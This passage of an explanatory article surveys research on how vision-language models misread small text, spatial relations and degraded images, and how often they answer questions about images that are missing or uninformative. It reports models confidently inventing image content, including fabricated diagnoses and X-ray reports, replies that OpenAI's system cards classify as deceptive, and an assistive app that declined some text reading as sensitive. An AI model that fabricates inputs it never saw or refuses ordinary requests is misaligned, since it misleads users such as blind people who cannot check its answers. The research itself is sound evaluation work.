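Resizing may remove the detail in small text before the model receives the picture. Suppose the kitchen photograph from the clock example also shows a jar whose label has capital letters 10 pixels tall. After resizing, the letters are 6.7 pixels tall for a newer Claude model, 3.8 for an older one, and 1.3 for GPT-6 Astra at its "low" setting. A capital E has three bars and two gaps, so drawing one cleanly takes five rows of pixels. At 3.8 pixels the bars start to run together, and at 1.3 pixels E, F and B look almost the same.

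*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested how large text must be for seven models to read it. Each image showed a random five-character code on a small label, with a thick red ring around it so that the model did not have to search. The label sat on a plain grey background of one of four sizes. The table gives the height of capital letters, in pixels of the original image, at which a model read the whole code correctly half the time.

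| Model and setting | Image 1,024 pixels wide | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

In small images, the models can read letters close to the test's minimum height of four pixels. In the largest images, the letters must be about three times as tall. Claude's service shrinks an image of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels to about 2,200 pixels wide, so the 12-pixel letters that Sonnet 5.5 can barely read are 3.3 pixels tall when the model receives them.

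To check that the shrinking was the cause, Vohra and Xu also ran the Claude models under the stricter limit for older versions. The current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels along each side, so if shrinking was the cause, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the old limit to be read. In the largest images the ratio was 1.73 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5, but in the next largest it was only about 1.55.

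Qwen3.8-27B fits this explanation less well. Its service doesn't shrink images at the three smaller sizes, yet the model needed letters of 5.4 pixels in the smallest and 9.0 pixels in the third. Small labels seem to be harder for it to read in larger images, even when the images aren't shrunk.

### Small things in large photographs

In ordinary photographs, the model also has to find the detail. V*Bench and HR-Bench are two common tests of this. *ViRA* (2026) describes V*Bench as 191 multiple-choice questions about the attributes and relative positions of small objects, and HR-Bench as 800 questions on 4K images and 800 on 8K images, each about one small object or the relation between several.

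*CVSearch* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 66.0% on V*Bench, 59.0% on the 4K half of HR-Bench and 55.5% on the 8K half. The 4K images are crops of the 8K ones around the relevant region. With the larger images, GPT-4o's score on single objects fell from 70% to 62%, but its score on relations between objects barely changed, from 48% to 49%. The extra surroundings apparently made objects harder to find or make out, while relations were already hard to judge in the smaller images.

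Vohra and Xu asked current models 601 questions from V*Bench, HR-Bench and a third collection, adding the option to answer that the image did not show enough detail to tell. When they sent the whole photograph, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 72.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 68.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol got 50.7%, mainly because OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the photographs as too large. Sol got 79.0% on the photographs that were accepted. A rejection lowers accuracy, but the user gets an error message rather than a made-up answer.

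The researchers then sent the same photographs cut into four or nine overlapping tiles, along with a smaller overview. If a model answered correctly with the tiles but not with the whole photograph, the detail had most likely been lost in the whole photograph, though a few answers will have changed by chance. In about half of these cases, Claude and Gemini models had chosen "not enough detail" when given the whole photograph. In the rest, Claude mostly gave a wrong answer with low confidence. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 made up 5% of these cases for Sonnet 5.5, 9% for Haiku 5.5, and 43% and 48% for the two Gemini models.

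On the printed codes, all seven models were much better at admitting that they could not read the text. When the letters were less than half the readable size, no model read any code correctly, and the models rarely claimed to have read one. Vohra and Xu think the format explains much of the contrast, because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess. The language prior doesn't help a model guess five random characters, and without a likely answer to give, models seem more likely to say they can't read the code.

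### Damaged and blurred text

Old documents, unlike random codes, are full of words that a model can guess. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, had open models transcribe 175 pages of microfilmed records from the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973–1985. On a typical page, the models made fewer errors than older text-recognition programs. Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for the best older program.

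The researchers told the models that accepted a prompt not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where the page was unreadable. In a region with no recoverable text, most of the models whose output they show still wrote plausible words. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from the language prior and not from traces of ink.

The unreadable region posed an unanswerable question, but other errors in the same study are true blind spots. The models replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, usually where the print was perfectly legible. They also added names to lists. Human rights investigations draw on the archive, so an added name could do real damage, but it hardly changes a page's error rate. Gardella and colleagues describe examples but don't count them, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

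The models were also inconsistent about spelling. In reasoning mode, Qwen 3.6 silently corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" as typed. A historian who noticed the preserved misspelling might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the whole transcription was faithful.

A document can be only partly legible. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a test with degraded documents, such as blurred identity cards, and gives the example of a prescription with clear dosage units but an unreadable frequency. A model should report the units and leave the frequency blank, even though it could guess the frequency from how such a medicine is usually taken.

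### Left, right, near and far

A vision encoder uses a position code to mark the row and column of each image patch. Apart from this code, it processes a patch in nearly the same way wherever the patch lies, so telling whether a cup is to the left or the right of a plate depends largely on the code.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, reversed the code for column position in three small open models without changing the image. The models then gave the same answer as for a mirror image of the photograph on 84.3% to 93.2% of left-right questions. But these questions have only two possible answers, so any damage to the code will flip some of them, and shifting the code by half the width of the image also flipped most. The researchers therefore scrambled the column positions in the code at random. Scrambles that reversed the order of the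 two objects flipped 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more answers than scrambles that kept it. The models' answers do follow the order of the objects in the code, but part of the effect comes from disrupting the code at all.

In most of the remaining errors, the model gives the same relation whichever object the question is about. For example, it answers that the cup is to the left of the plate and also that the plate is to the left of the cup. These answers contradict each other, so anyone who asks the question both ways can catch the mistake without looking at the picture.

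Larger models make left-right errors too. *SpatialChain* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 scored 76% on "left of" and 83% on "right of", with more than 300 examples of each. It scored 93% on "in front of" and 100% on "behind", but the test contained only three examples of "behind". The paper attributes the gap to the fact that a model can often guess what is in front of what from how people usually describe such things. Left and right are harder to guess this way because, for example, a cup is as likely to be on the left of a plate as on the right.

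In robot scenes, the order of difficulty is reversed. *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026) found that models did better on left and right than on depth. When asked to report the spatial relations between the objects in view, they had F1 scores of 0.23 for "in front of" and 0.22 for "behind". F1 combines the share of reported relations that are right with the share of true relations that the model reports, and a perfect score is 1. Guessing from typical scenes probably helps less on a robot's worktop, where almost anything can be in front of anything else.

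Models often judge how far away an object is by its height in the picture, because things farther away on a floor or table usually appear higher. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' depth answers followed this height. The shortcut works for two chairs in a room but fails for a lamp that hangs close to the camera. Cui and colleagues also cite a study of 14 models in which the capable ones judged left and right from the image but, for vertical relations, relied largely on expectations. Such a model can correctly answer that the cup is on the table without checking the image.

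Left and right also depend on who is looking. If a woman facing the camera mentions "the mug on my left", the mug is on the right of the picture. Models tend to assume the camera's viewpoint when the question leaves it open, according to studies that Cui and colleagues cite. In *Contextual Observer Grounding*, Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026) tested whether models could locate things in 3D scenes from a speaker's description. The models still had difficulty when the researchers made the speaker's viewpoint explicit, so they struggle to work out directions from the right viewpoint as well as to choose it.

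### Are the models blind?

The title of the BlindTest paper annoyed some readers. The paper's abstract originally compared the models' sight, at best, to that of a person with myopia, and at worst to "an intelligent person that is blind making educated guesses". Willison (2024) quoted and objected to this passage in a blog post named after the paper, *Vision language models are blind*. He found the failures interesting and useful to know about, but did not think they justified calling the models blind. He pointed out that language models can't count the letters in a word either, and that this doesn't make them useless.

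Neither a short-sighted person nor a blind person making guesses is a very good comparison for the BlindTest results. A short-sighted person sees better when things are bigger, but the models did about as well on the crossing lines with images 384 pixels wide as with images three times that size. Moving the rings apart wouldn't help a blind person guess, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 66% to 100%.

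In another BlindTest task, a red oval surrounded one letter of a long word. The models could spell out the word but often named a letter next to the circled one, which suggests they could detect roughly where the oval was. "Blind" is a more accurate description for the five-legged animals, where most answers could have been given from the animal's name alone, although the models still had to recognise the animal.

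Newer models are better at tasks of this kind. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that had stumped the best models of 2025, although Google's Gemini models did not. But it also reported that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were only about as good at geometric reasoning as young children.

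A month later, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) published a much harder test in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Its 17 tasks include counting the closed loops in a tangle, following a rope through its crossings while listing the labels along it, and counting the shapes that match a template. The researchers made the positions, shapes and paths too irregular to describe in a sentence, so a viewer has to keep looking back at the picture. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96.1%.

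Neither comparison repeats BlindTest, so their figures can't be compared directly with the 58.07% from 2024. The two results from 2026 can easily both be true, since a model that has learned to count a few overlapping rings may still lose track of a rope in a tangle. With five problems per task, the scores on single tasks mean little, but GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that in the tracing tasks, models typically fail by guessing where a path ends from where it starts, without following the steps in between.

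## What do models say when there is no image at all?

When a model misreads a clock, it is hard to tell how much of its answer came from the picture. But if a user asks about a photograph that failed to upload, every visual detail in the reply must come from the wording of the question and the model's training.

Asadi and colleagues call such replies mirages, and wrote a test named Phantom-0 to find out how common they are. It has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, handwriting and circuit diagrams. The researchers sent each question as text alone, with no hint that anything was missing. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as what phase the moon is in, they added "Answer based on the image."

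When asked about an image that wasn't there, the models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described it instead of asking for it more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 described a normal chest X-ray in a radiology report with the usual headings. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd and gave the number plate of a car from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle, and each listed the features that supposedly identified it.

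Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that did neither. This measure is slightly broader than their definition of a mirage, which requires a description of something visual, so a reply of only "Mars" would count toward the rate. The rates may therefore be somewhat too high, although the printed examples leave little doubt that many of the replies were real mirages.

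The rates also depend heavily on the prompt, and models tend to answer as if there is an image when the text implies one. Developers often tell a model that it is a vision-language assistant and should base its statements on the visual evidence. With that instruction, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the apps have extra safeguards. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question seemed to cancel the apps' advantage.

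### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, without providing an image. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

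The prompt probably encouraged this, since it stated that one image was attached, described it as "my" mole or scan, and required a diagnosis. People who ask such questions are often worried about something, and published medical images presumably show disease more often than an average clinic's scans do. If so, the model leans towards disease for the same kind of reason that models lean towards 10:10 on clocks. The experiment covered only one model. GPT-5's invented X-ray was normal, which could be the more dangerous mistake for a patient whose real X-ray shows a tumour.

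### Good marks without images

Mirages are often correct on some tests. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of image and video understanding, once normally and once with the images left out. They define the mirage score as the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without images and 76.0% with them, so its mirage score is 63%.

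The table gives the scores of two models on MMMU-Pro and two biomedical tests, calculated from the study's counts and accuracies.

| Test | Random choice | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
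| MicroVQA | 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | 20% | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |

Across all six tests, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when they had no images. This percentage, the mirage score, overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that got 70% of them right with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the 25% expected from random choice from both of GPT-5.1's results on MMMU-Pro lowers its mirage score from 63% to 45%.

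Asadi and colleagues also write that for every model and test, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. The counts may come from a separate run, but if they don't, the claim is too strong.

Most of these prompts did not allow the models to report that the image was missing. They referred to the image as if it were there, and the multiple-choice prompts required exactly one option. The scores therefore show how far the answers can be inferred from the questions, but little about whether a model would report a missing image if the prompt allowed it.

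Some questions about images contain strong clues to their answers. ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of its questions and answers without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a model looked at the X-rays. The result also doesn't mean that the model knows more about chests than radiologists do, because they had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source.

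### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. To compare several models on a test, they first run each one without images, then remove every question that any model got right. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. The models' ranking changed on two of the three tests.

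The method also discards many good questions. If three models each pick one of four options at random, at least one will be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). With five options the figure is 49%. B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions, so luck alone could account for more than half of the removals. The method also leaves an unusually hard set, because it keeps only questions that none of the models answered correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

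### When the model is told to guess

Test designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on the same three tests, also asking it to write down its reason. Accuracy was lower on all three than without these added instructions. In MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did worse with them in 23 subject categories, better in five and equally well in two. If the wording made no difference, a split as uneven as 23 to 5 would come up about once in a thousand tries.

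They infer that the model has at least two ways of answering. In one, it treats its answer as a guess and reasons cautiously from the text. In the other, it behaves as though an image existed, which somehow lets it use patterns in the questions that it otherwise doesn't.

The drop in accuracy is probably real, but there are more ordinary explanations for it. A model that is told to guess may put in less work, and the request for a written reason may also have changed how it answered. Memorisation could also explain the drop. All three tests are public, so their questions and answers may have been in the training data, and an unusual extra sentence makes the prompt look less like the memorised text. In a side experiment that fits this explanation, naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both tests where the researchers tried it.

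The model could choose the most likely option and then describe an image to match. None of these explanations requires it to build an imaginary picture and consult it. Asadi and colleagues observe that the descriptions tend to be of images that would lead to the chosen answer, and they call their account of the mechanism inferential.

Two further runs would help identify the cause. One would keep the images attached and add the request to guess. If accuracy fell there too, the wording would be at least part of the cause. The other would tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its full effort, without using the word "guess". Whatever the cause, test designers who rely on the usual method will miss some of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

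### Training a model to admit that the image is missing

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that earlier models would answer questions about images that were not available. To address this, the company built training tasks in which it removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools the model needed, or set impossible coding jobs. It rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

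To test the result, OpenAI removed all the figures from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific figures. It measured the share of replies that a classifier labelled as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The rate was 0.87 for o3, the previous reasoning model, and 0.09 for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The word "deceptive" suggests intent more strongly than the measurement does, but the drop is very large. However, the test closely resembles the training, so it can't show how far the improvement extends to other kinds of missing input.

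The improvement didn't last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results for two newer models.

| CharXiv with the figures removed | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54% |

A strict requirement is an instruction such as "Only output an integer", which doesn't allow the model to say that the figure is missing. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following such instructions. This accounts for the difference between its two scores, but GPT-5.2 still did worse than GPT-5.1 under the lenient requirements, which allowed it to report the missing figure. OpenAI's launch announcement reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 88.7% on CharXiv with the figures and a programming tool, so poor chart reading doesn't explain this either.

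Researchers who test perception often use strict output requirements, as in the Edinburgh clock study, because they make answers easy to grade.

Overall deception rates can also hide this kind of change. In the same update, OpenAI reports that deception in ordinary ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, while the missing-figure results got worse.

### Later system cards

The safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) include no score for missing images. For both models, OpenAI instead estimated how often various deceptive behaviours would occur in typical ChatGPT conversations. These estimates are a better guide to everyday use, but missing images are presumably rare in such conversations, so even a large change in how models handle them might not show up.

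The two cards address this question only indirectly. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context that may be missing in health conversations. It also estimated a rise in fabricated facts for GPT-5.5, but suspects that the way it removed personal details from conversations caused false alarms.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a related test for "input hallucinations", in which a model invents the content of missing inputs or claims to have tools that it lacks. The test uses 500 prompts that refer to missing context, such as an absent attachment. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview handled 93.8% of these honestly and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 91.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate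 inputs. These results are not directly comparable with mirage rates because the missing context need not be an image.

### How 9% and more than 60% can both be right

Mirage rates averaged more than 60% in the Stanford study, which included GPT-5. In OpenAI's test, however, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive replies only 9% of the time. Several differences could explain the gap.

Asadi and colleagues ran GPT models with and without reasoning, and their 60% is an average over many models and topics, while OpenAI's 9% is for one model with reasoning on. The questions also differ, since a question about a particular scientific figure often has no typical answer, whereas "What is the common name of this plant?" has plenty of plausible ones. But o3 answered 87% of the time on the figure questions, so the type of question can't be enough to stop a model from answering. The training must have mattered,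 and OpenAI's test was much closer to the training than Phantom-0 was.

The two tests also count different things. Suppose a user asks about a clock, sends no picture, and gets the reply "I can't see an image, but most pictured clocks show 10:10." This is not a mirage by the Stanford definition, because the reply mentions the missing image. OpenAI describes the later version of its test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, so the same reply would arguably count against the model. A reply of just "10:10" would count against the model in both tests. Because OpenAI's description changed, some of the apparent rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 may come from how OpenAI scored the replies.

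OpenAI's own rates for GPT-5.2, 54% and 88.8%, are roughly similar to the Stanford results.

### Mirages with the image present

A model might answer the same way even when it has the image, without making much use of it. *Mirage Probes* looked for signs of this inside two open models, a 2-billion-parameter Ovis model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers labelled a reply according to what the model did when the image was removed. The reply was "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if it said it couldn't answer. They set aside the cases in between.

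They also reworded each question four times and built their main training set from questions where, for the same image, some wordings led to a mirage-like reply and others did not. A probe trained on these pairs can't succeed just by recognising the topic.

Across three tests combined, simple probes on the models' activations told the two kinds of reply apart 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, against 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the replies got 65% and 52%. The activations therefore contain some information that this classifier could not get from the wording, but the probes were only seven to nine percentage points better. They may have picked up something fairly mundane, such as whether the question has an obvious likely answer.

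Another type of probe, which used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, did much better. Its accuracy on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD was 97% for Ovis and 96% for Qwen. But the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image, so the probe's input included activations from the run that helped decide the label. This makes its accuracy much less impressive than it looks.

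*Mirage Probes* proposes that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms a "spurious image", a false visual representation, and answers from that. The evidence comes mainly from differences between tests. The researchers measured how much the text of a question changes the probability that a model gives to the right answer:

PHI(Q) = log p(a\* | Q) − log p(a\* | Q∅)

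Here a\* is the right answer, Q is the question, and Q∅ is an empty prompt that asks only "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. If the logarithms are natural, the text made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the text made the right answer less likely. Ovis still gave mirage-like replies on VQA-RAD, and the probes detected those most easily. The researchers suggest that when the text does not help, the model invents an image.

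A simpler possibility is that a question can steer a model firmly towards a wrong answer, which the formula misses because it tracks only the right one. A model could assume a scan is normal because most answers in its training data were "normal", without forming any picture of a normal scan. Other results also fit the theory poorly. The probes found no trace of mirages in the vision encoder or the connector. Training separate probes on questions that need the image and questions that don't might be expected to make the replies easier to distinguish, but it did not. *Mirage Probes* presents the distinction as a hypothesis that needs to be tested by altering the activations and observing the effect on the answers.

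### From missing images to misread ones

A missing image is even easier to detect than a covered clock, because it produces no visual tokens and a few lines of code could catch it by counting attachments. A blank image is an intermediate case, since it does produce visual tokens. A model could learn to report every missing image and still misread clocks with full confidence.

One result suggests that learning to admit an image is missing doesn't help a model much in recognizing other questions it can't answer. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer. GPT-5 properly abstained on 0.53 of them, compared with 0.44 for o3. This gain is small next to the fall from 0.87 to 0.09 in the rate of confident answers about missing figures. A question about a clock that the model misreads is even less like the training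 cases, because it does have an answer.

Removing the image is more useful as a comparison, to test whether a model's answers depend on the picture at all. Asadi and colleagues recommend building this check into systems that use several models, and report that it reduced the mirage rate to zero in one such system for diagnosing heart conditions. The check would flag a model that answers 10:10 whatever the clock shows, but not one that confuses the hour and minute hands, since that answer does depend on the picture.

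The questions that survived B-Clean allow a rough version of this comparison, because none of the three models had answered them correctly without images. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly, so it must have been using the pictures. On MicroVQA, which shows microscope images, it scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. It had answered about 75% of the removed MicroVQA questions correctly. The surviving questions are harder than average, but a model that could read these images well should still have beaten chance. GPT-5.1 may have been unable to make out what the images showed, or it may have seen it and given the more plausible answer anyway.

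## Do models say so when the image does not show the answer?

Blind people have more use for these models than most, but they can't check the answer against the picture, and they often can't tell whether the photograph shows what they are asking about. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) introduced 31,173 questions that blind people had asked through an app about photographs they had taken. The researchers collected ten new answers to each question from crowd workers, who could also reply that the image was too poor or did not contain the answer. According to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), 28% of the VizWiz questions are unanswerable.

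People answered the questions in the original app, but vision-language models now do much of this work. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. Of the app's first descriptions of photographs, 91.8% contained no invented details. But participants often asked follow-up questions. The app gave false information in reply to 22.2% of the 549 that the photographs could answer, and declined to answer 10.8%.

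The app did worst at reading text, where 34.6% of its replies contained false information. Some mistakes were small, such as reading a 200 mg medicine dose as 100 mg. The app declined to read text 28 times, mostly because it classified the content as sensitive. When the text was unreadable, it gave a confident-sounding answer instead of declining.

One participant asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese. The app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby found some. Such errors are hard to catch alone. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an earlier study in which blind people noticed only half of an app's mistakes about common foods, even after several attempts. In interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), people said they would double-check anything involving medicine, but they often blamed smaller errors on their own lighting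 or camera angle. So when a model misreads a clear photograph, the user may think the photograph was bad.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of difficult images. They pointed out an average of 0.53 claims per image when given a single description, and 2.62 when given a summary of nine descriptions from three models with the disagreements marked. Part of the increase must come from nine descriptions having more errors to find than one.

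People flagged 24 claims in single descriptions, 13 because the description lacked detail and five because its wording was uncertain. A confabulated answer is usually detailed and certain, so it has neither warning sign.

### Making questions that have no answer

Most collections of image questions contain few unanswerable ones, so researchers have to make them. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) made them in four ways for their practice set. They paired a question with the wrong image, asked about an object that was not in the image, put a false assumption into the question, or removed the right answer from a list of options.

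The best-known benchmarks use similar methods. MM-UPD has multiple-choice questions in which the image doesn't match the question, the options don't match the question, or the right option is missing. Each is paired with a solvable version. UNK-VQA alters either the image or the question. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni note in *TRAPSBench* (2026) that CertainlyUncertain uses inpainting, which means that software edits the photograph so that the same question has an answer in one version and none in the other.

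Other benchmarks test how models handle false assumptions. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks, for instance, whether an absent object is to the left or right of one that is present. Qwen3-VL models scored 81% to 88% on a version that warned them the object might not be there. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same false description over several turns of a conversation and found that 20 models differed widely in how often they corrected the user.

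Questions designed to be unanswerable can be identifiable from the text or image alone. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, trained small classifiers to predict whether a question was answerable, using features from a Qwen model that had received only the text or only the image. The text-only classifier was correct on about 90% of the MM-UPD questions. On one part of TUBench, the image-only classifier was correct 99.7% of the time, apparently because the benchmark's makers had blanked out cells in tables. On UNK-VQA, the classifiers did little better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, scoring 54% with text and 53% with images. A high score on MM-UPD might therefore show only that a model notices odd combinations of questions and options.

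He and Chen built a benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited photographs. They removed questions whose wording gave away the answer, had a second model check the rest against the pictures, and kept 1,852. They then asked eight open and three closed models either the question itself or whether it could be answered.

| Models and prompt | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
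|---|---|---|
| Open, asked the question | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Closed, asked the question | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Open, asked if it was answerable | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Closed, asked if it was answerable | 94.9% | 31.6% |

When asked outright whether a question could be answered, the models recognised most of the unanswerable ones, though the closed models also rejected nearly a third of the answerable ones. The gap between the closed models' rejection rates for unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 14 to 63 percentage points, so they were not just saying no more often.

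Whether models abstain also depends on what is wrong with the evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three frontier models on 2,079 questions. The models abstained when the image or text evidence was absent, but tried to make sense of evidence that was degraded or contradictory. A misread clock is closer to the degraded case.

### Videos with the ending removed

TRAPSBench is the most thorough of these tests. Pramono and colleagues used a simulator to generate its 1,404 pairs of short videos and questions about simple physics. Each pair has a control, in which the video shows the answer, and a "void", which differs in one respect that makes the question unanswerable.

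In 202 pairs, something opaque hides the part of the scene that matters, such as a wall in front of a collision. In another 500, the process is too sensitive to predict, such as a tumbling die or a ball on a seesaw, and the void video stops before the outcome. The remaining 702 pairs use the same video twice and change the question. Some changed questions ask for a detail nobody could observe, and others make no sense, such as "What is the weight of the red color?" Because a simulator produced the scenes, the right answers are known exactly and there are no traces of photo editing.

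The researchers tested 16 models from five families. In the standard prompt, they told each model that it was part of a robot and that accuracy and efficiency were critical, and they did not mention abstaining. Three models judged the replies by majority vote, and one of them, Qwen3-VL Instruct, was also among the 16 tested. A reply that expressed doubt but still chose an answer counted as an answer.

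The score is

PECS = A × max(0, R − F)

where A is accuracy on the controls, R is the share of voids on which the model abstains, and F is the share of controls on which it abstains. GPT-5 Pro had A = 0.72, R = 0.18 and F = 0.007, which gives 0.72 × 0.173, or about 0.125. The published score is 0.126, because the researchers calculated it for each of four parts of the benchmark and then averaged.

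A model that never abstains scores zero, because R and F are both zero. One that always abstains also scores zero, because it gets no control right. A model gets a perfect score of 1 only if it answers every control correctly and abstains on every void.

| Model | Accuracy on controls | Abstained on voids | Abstained on controls | Score | Score when told it may say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
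| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% | 38% | 1.4% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% | 43% | 2.8% | 0.160 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 0.7% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.224 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best spontaneous score, 0.292, although several models were more accurate. Newer models may do better.

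### Permission to say "I don't know"

The last column comes from a prompt with one extra sentence of instructions, which was to respond "I don't know" rather than guess if there was too little evidence. Across the 14 Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5 models, the extra sentence increased the abstention rate on voids by a median factor of 2.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 30% to 83%, while its mistaken abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. Accuracy on the controls hardly changed for most models. A version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller reasoning budget had the best score, 0.568.

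The sentence worked less well for the small Gemma 4 E4B, which started abstaining on 25.6% of the controls too.

Since one sentence makes so much difference, the low spontaneous scores must partly reflect how the models interpret their instructions. A robot's reasoning module told to be efficient might reasonably give its best guess. The results also make it hard to call one model more cautious than another. On Tripathi's benchmark of visibility in photographs, which gives credit for abstaining, GPT-5 abstained on 78 of 300 questions, the most of the nine models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14, the fewest. But on TRAPSBench with the standard prompt, every version of GPT-5 abstained on fewer of the voids than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

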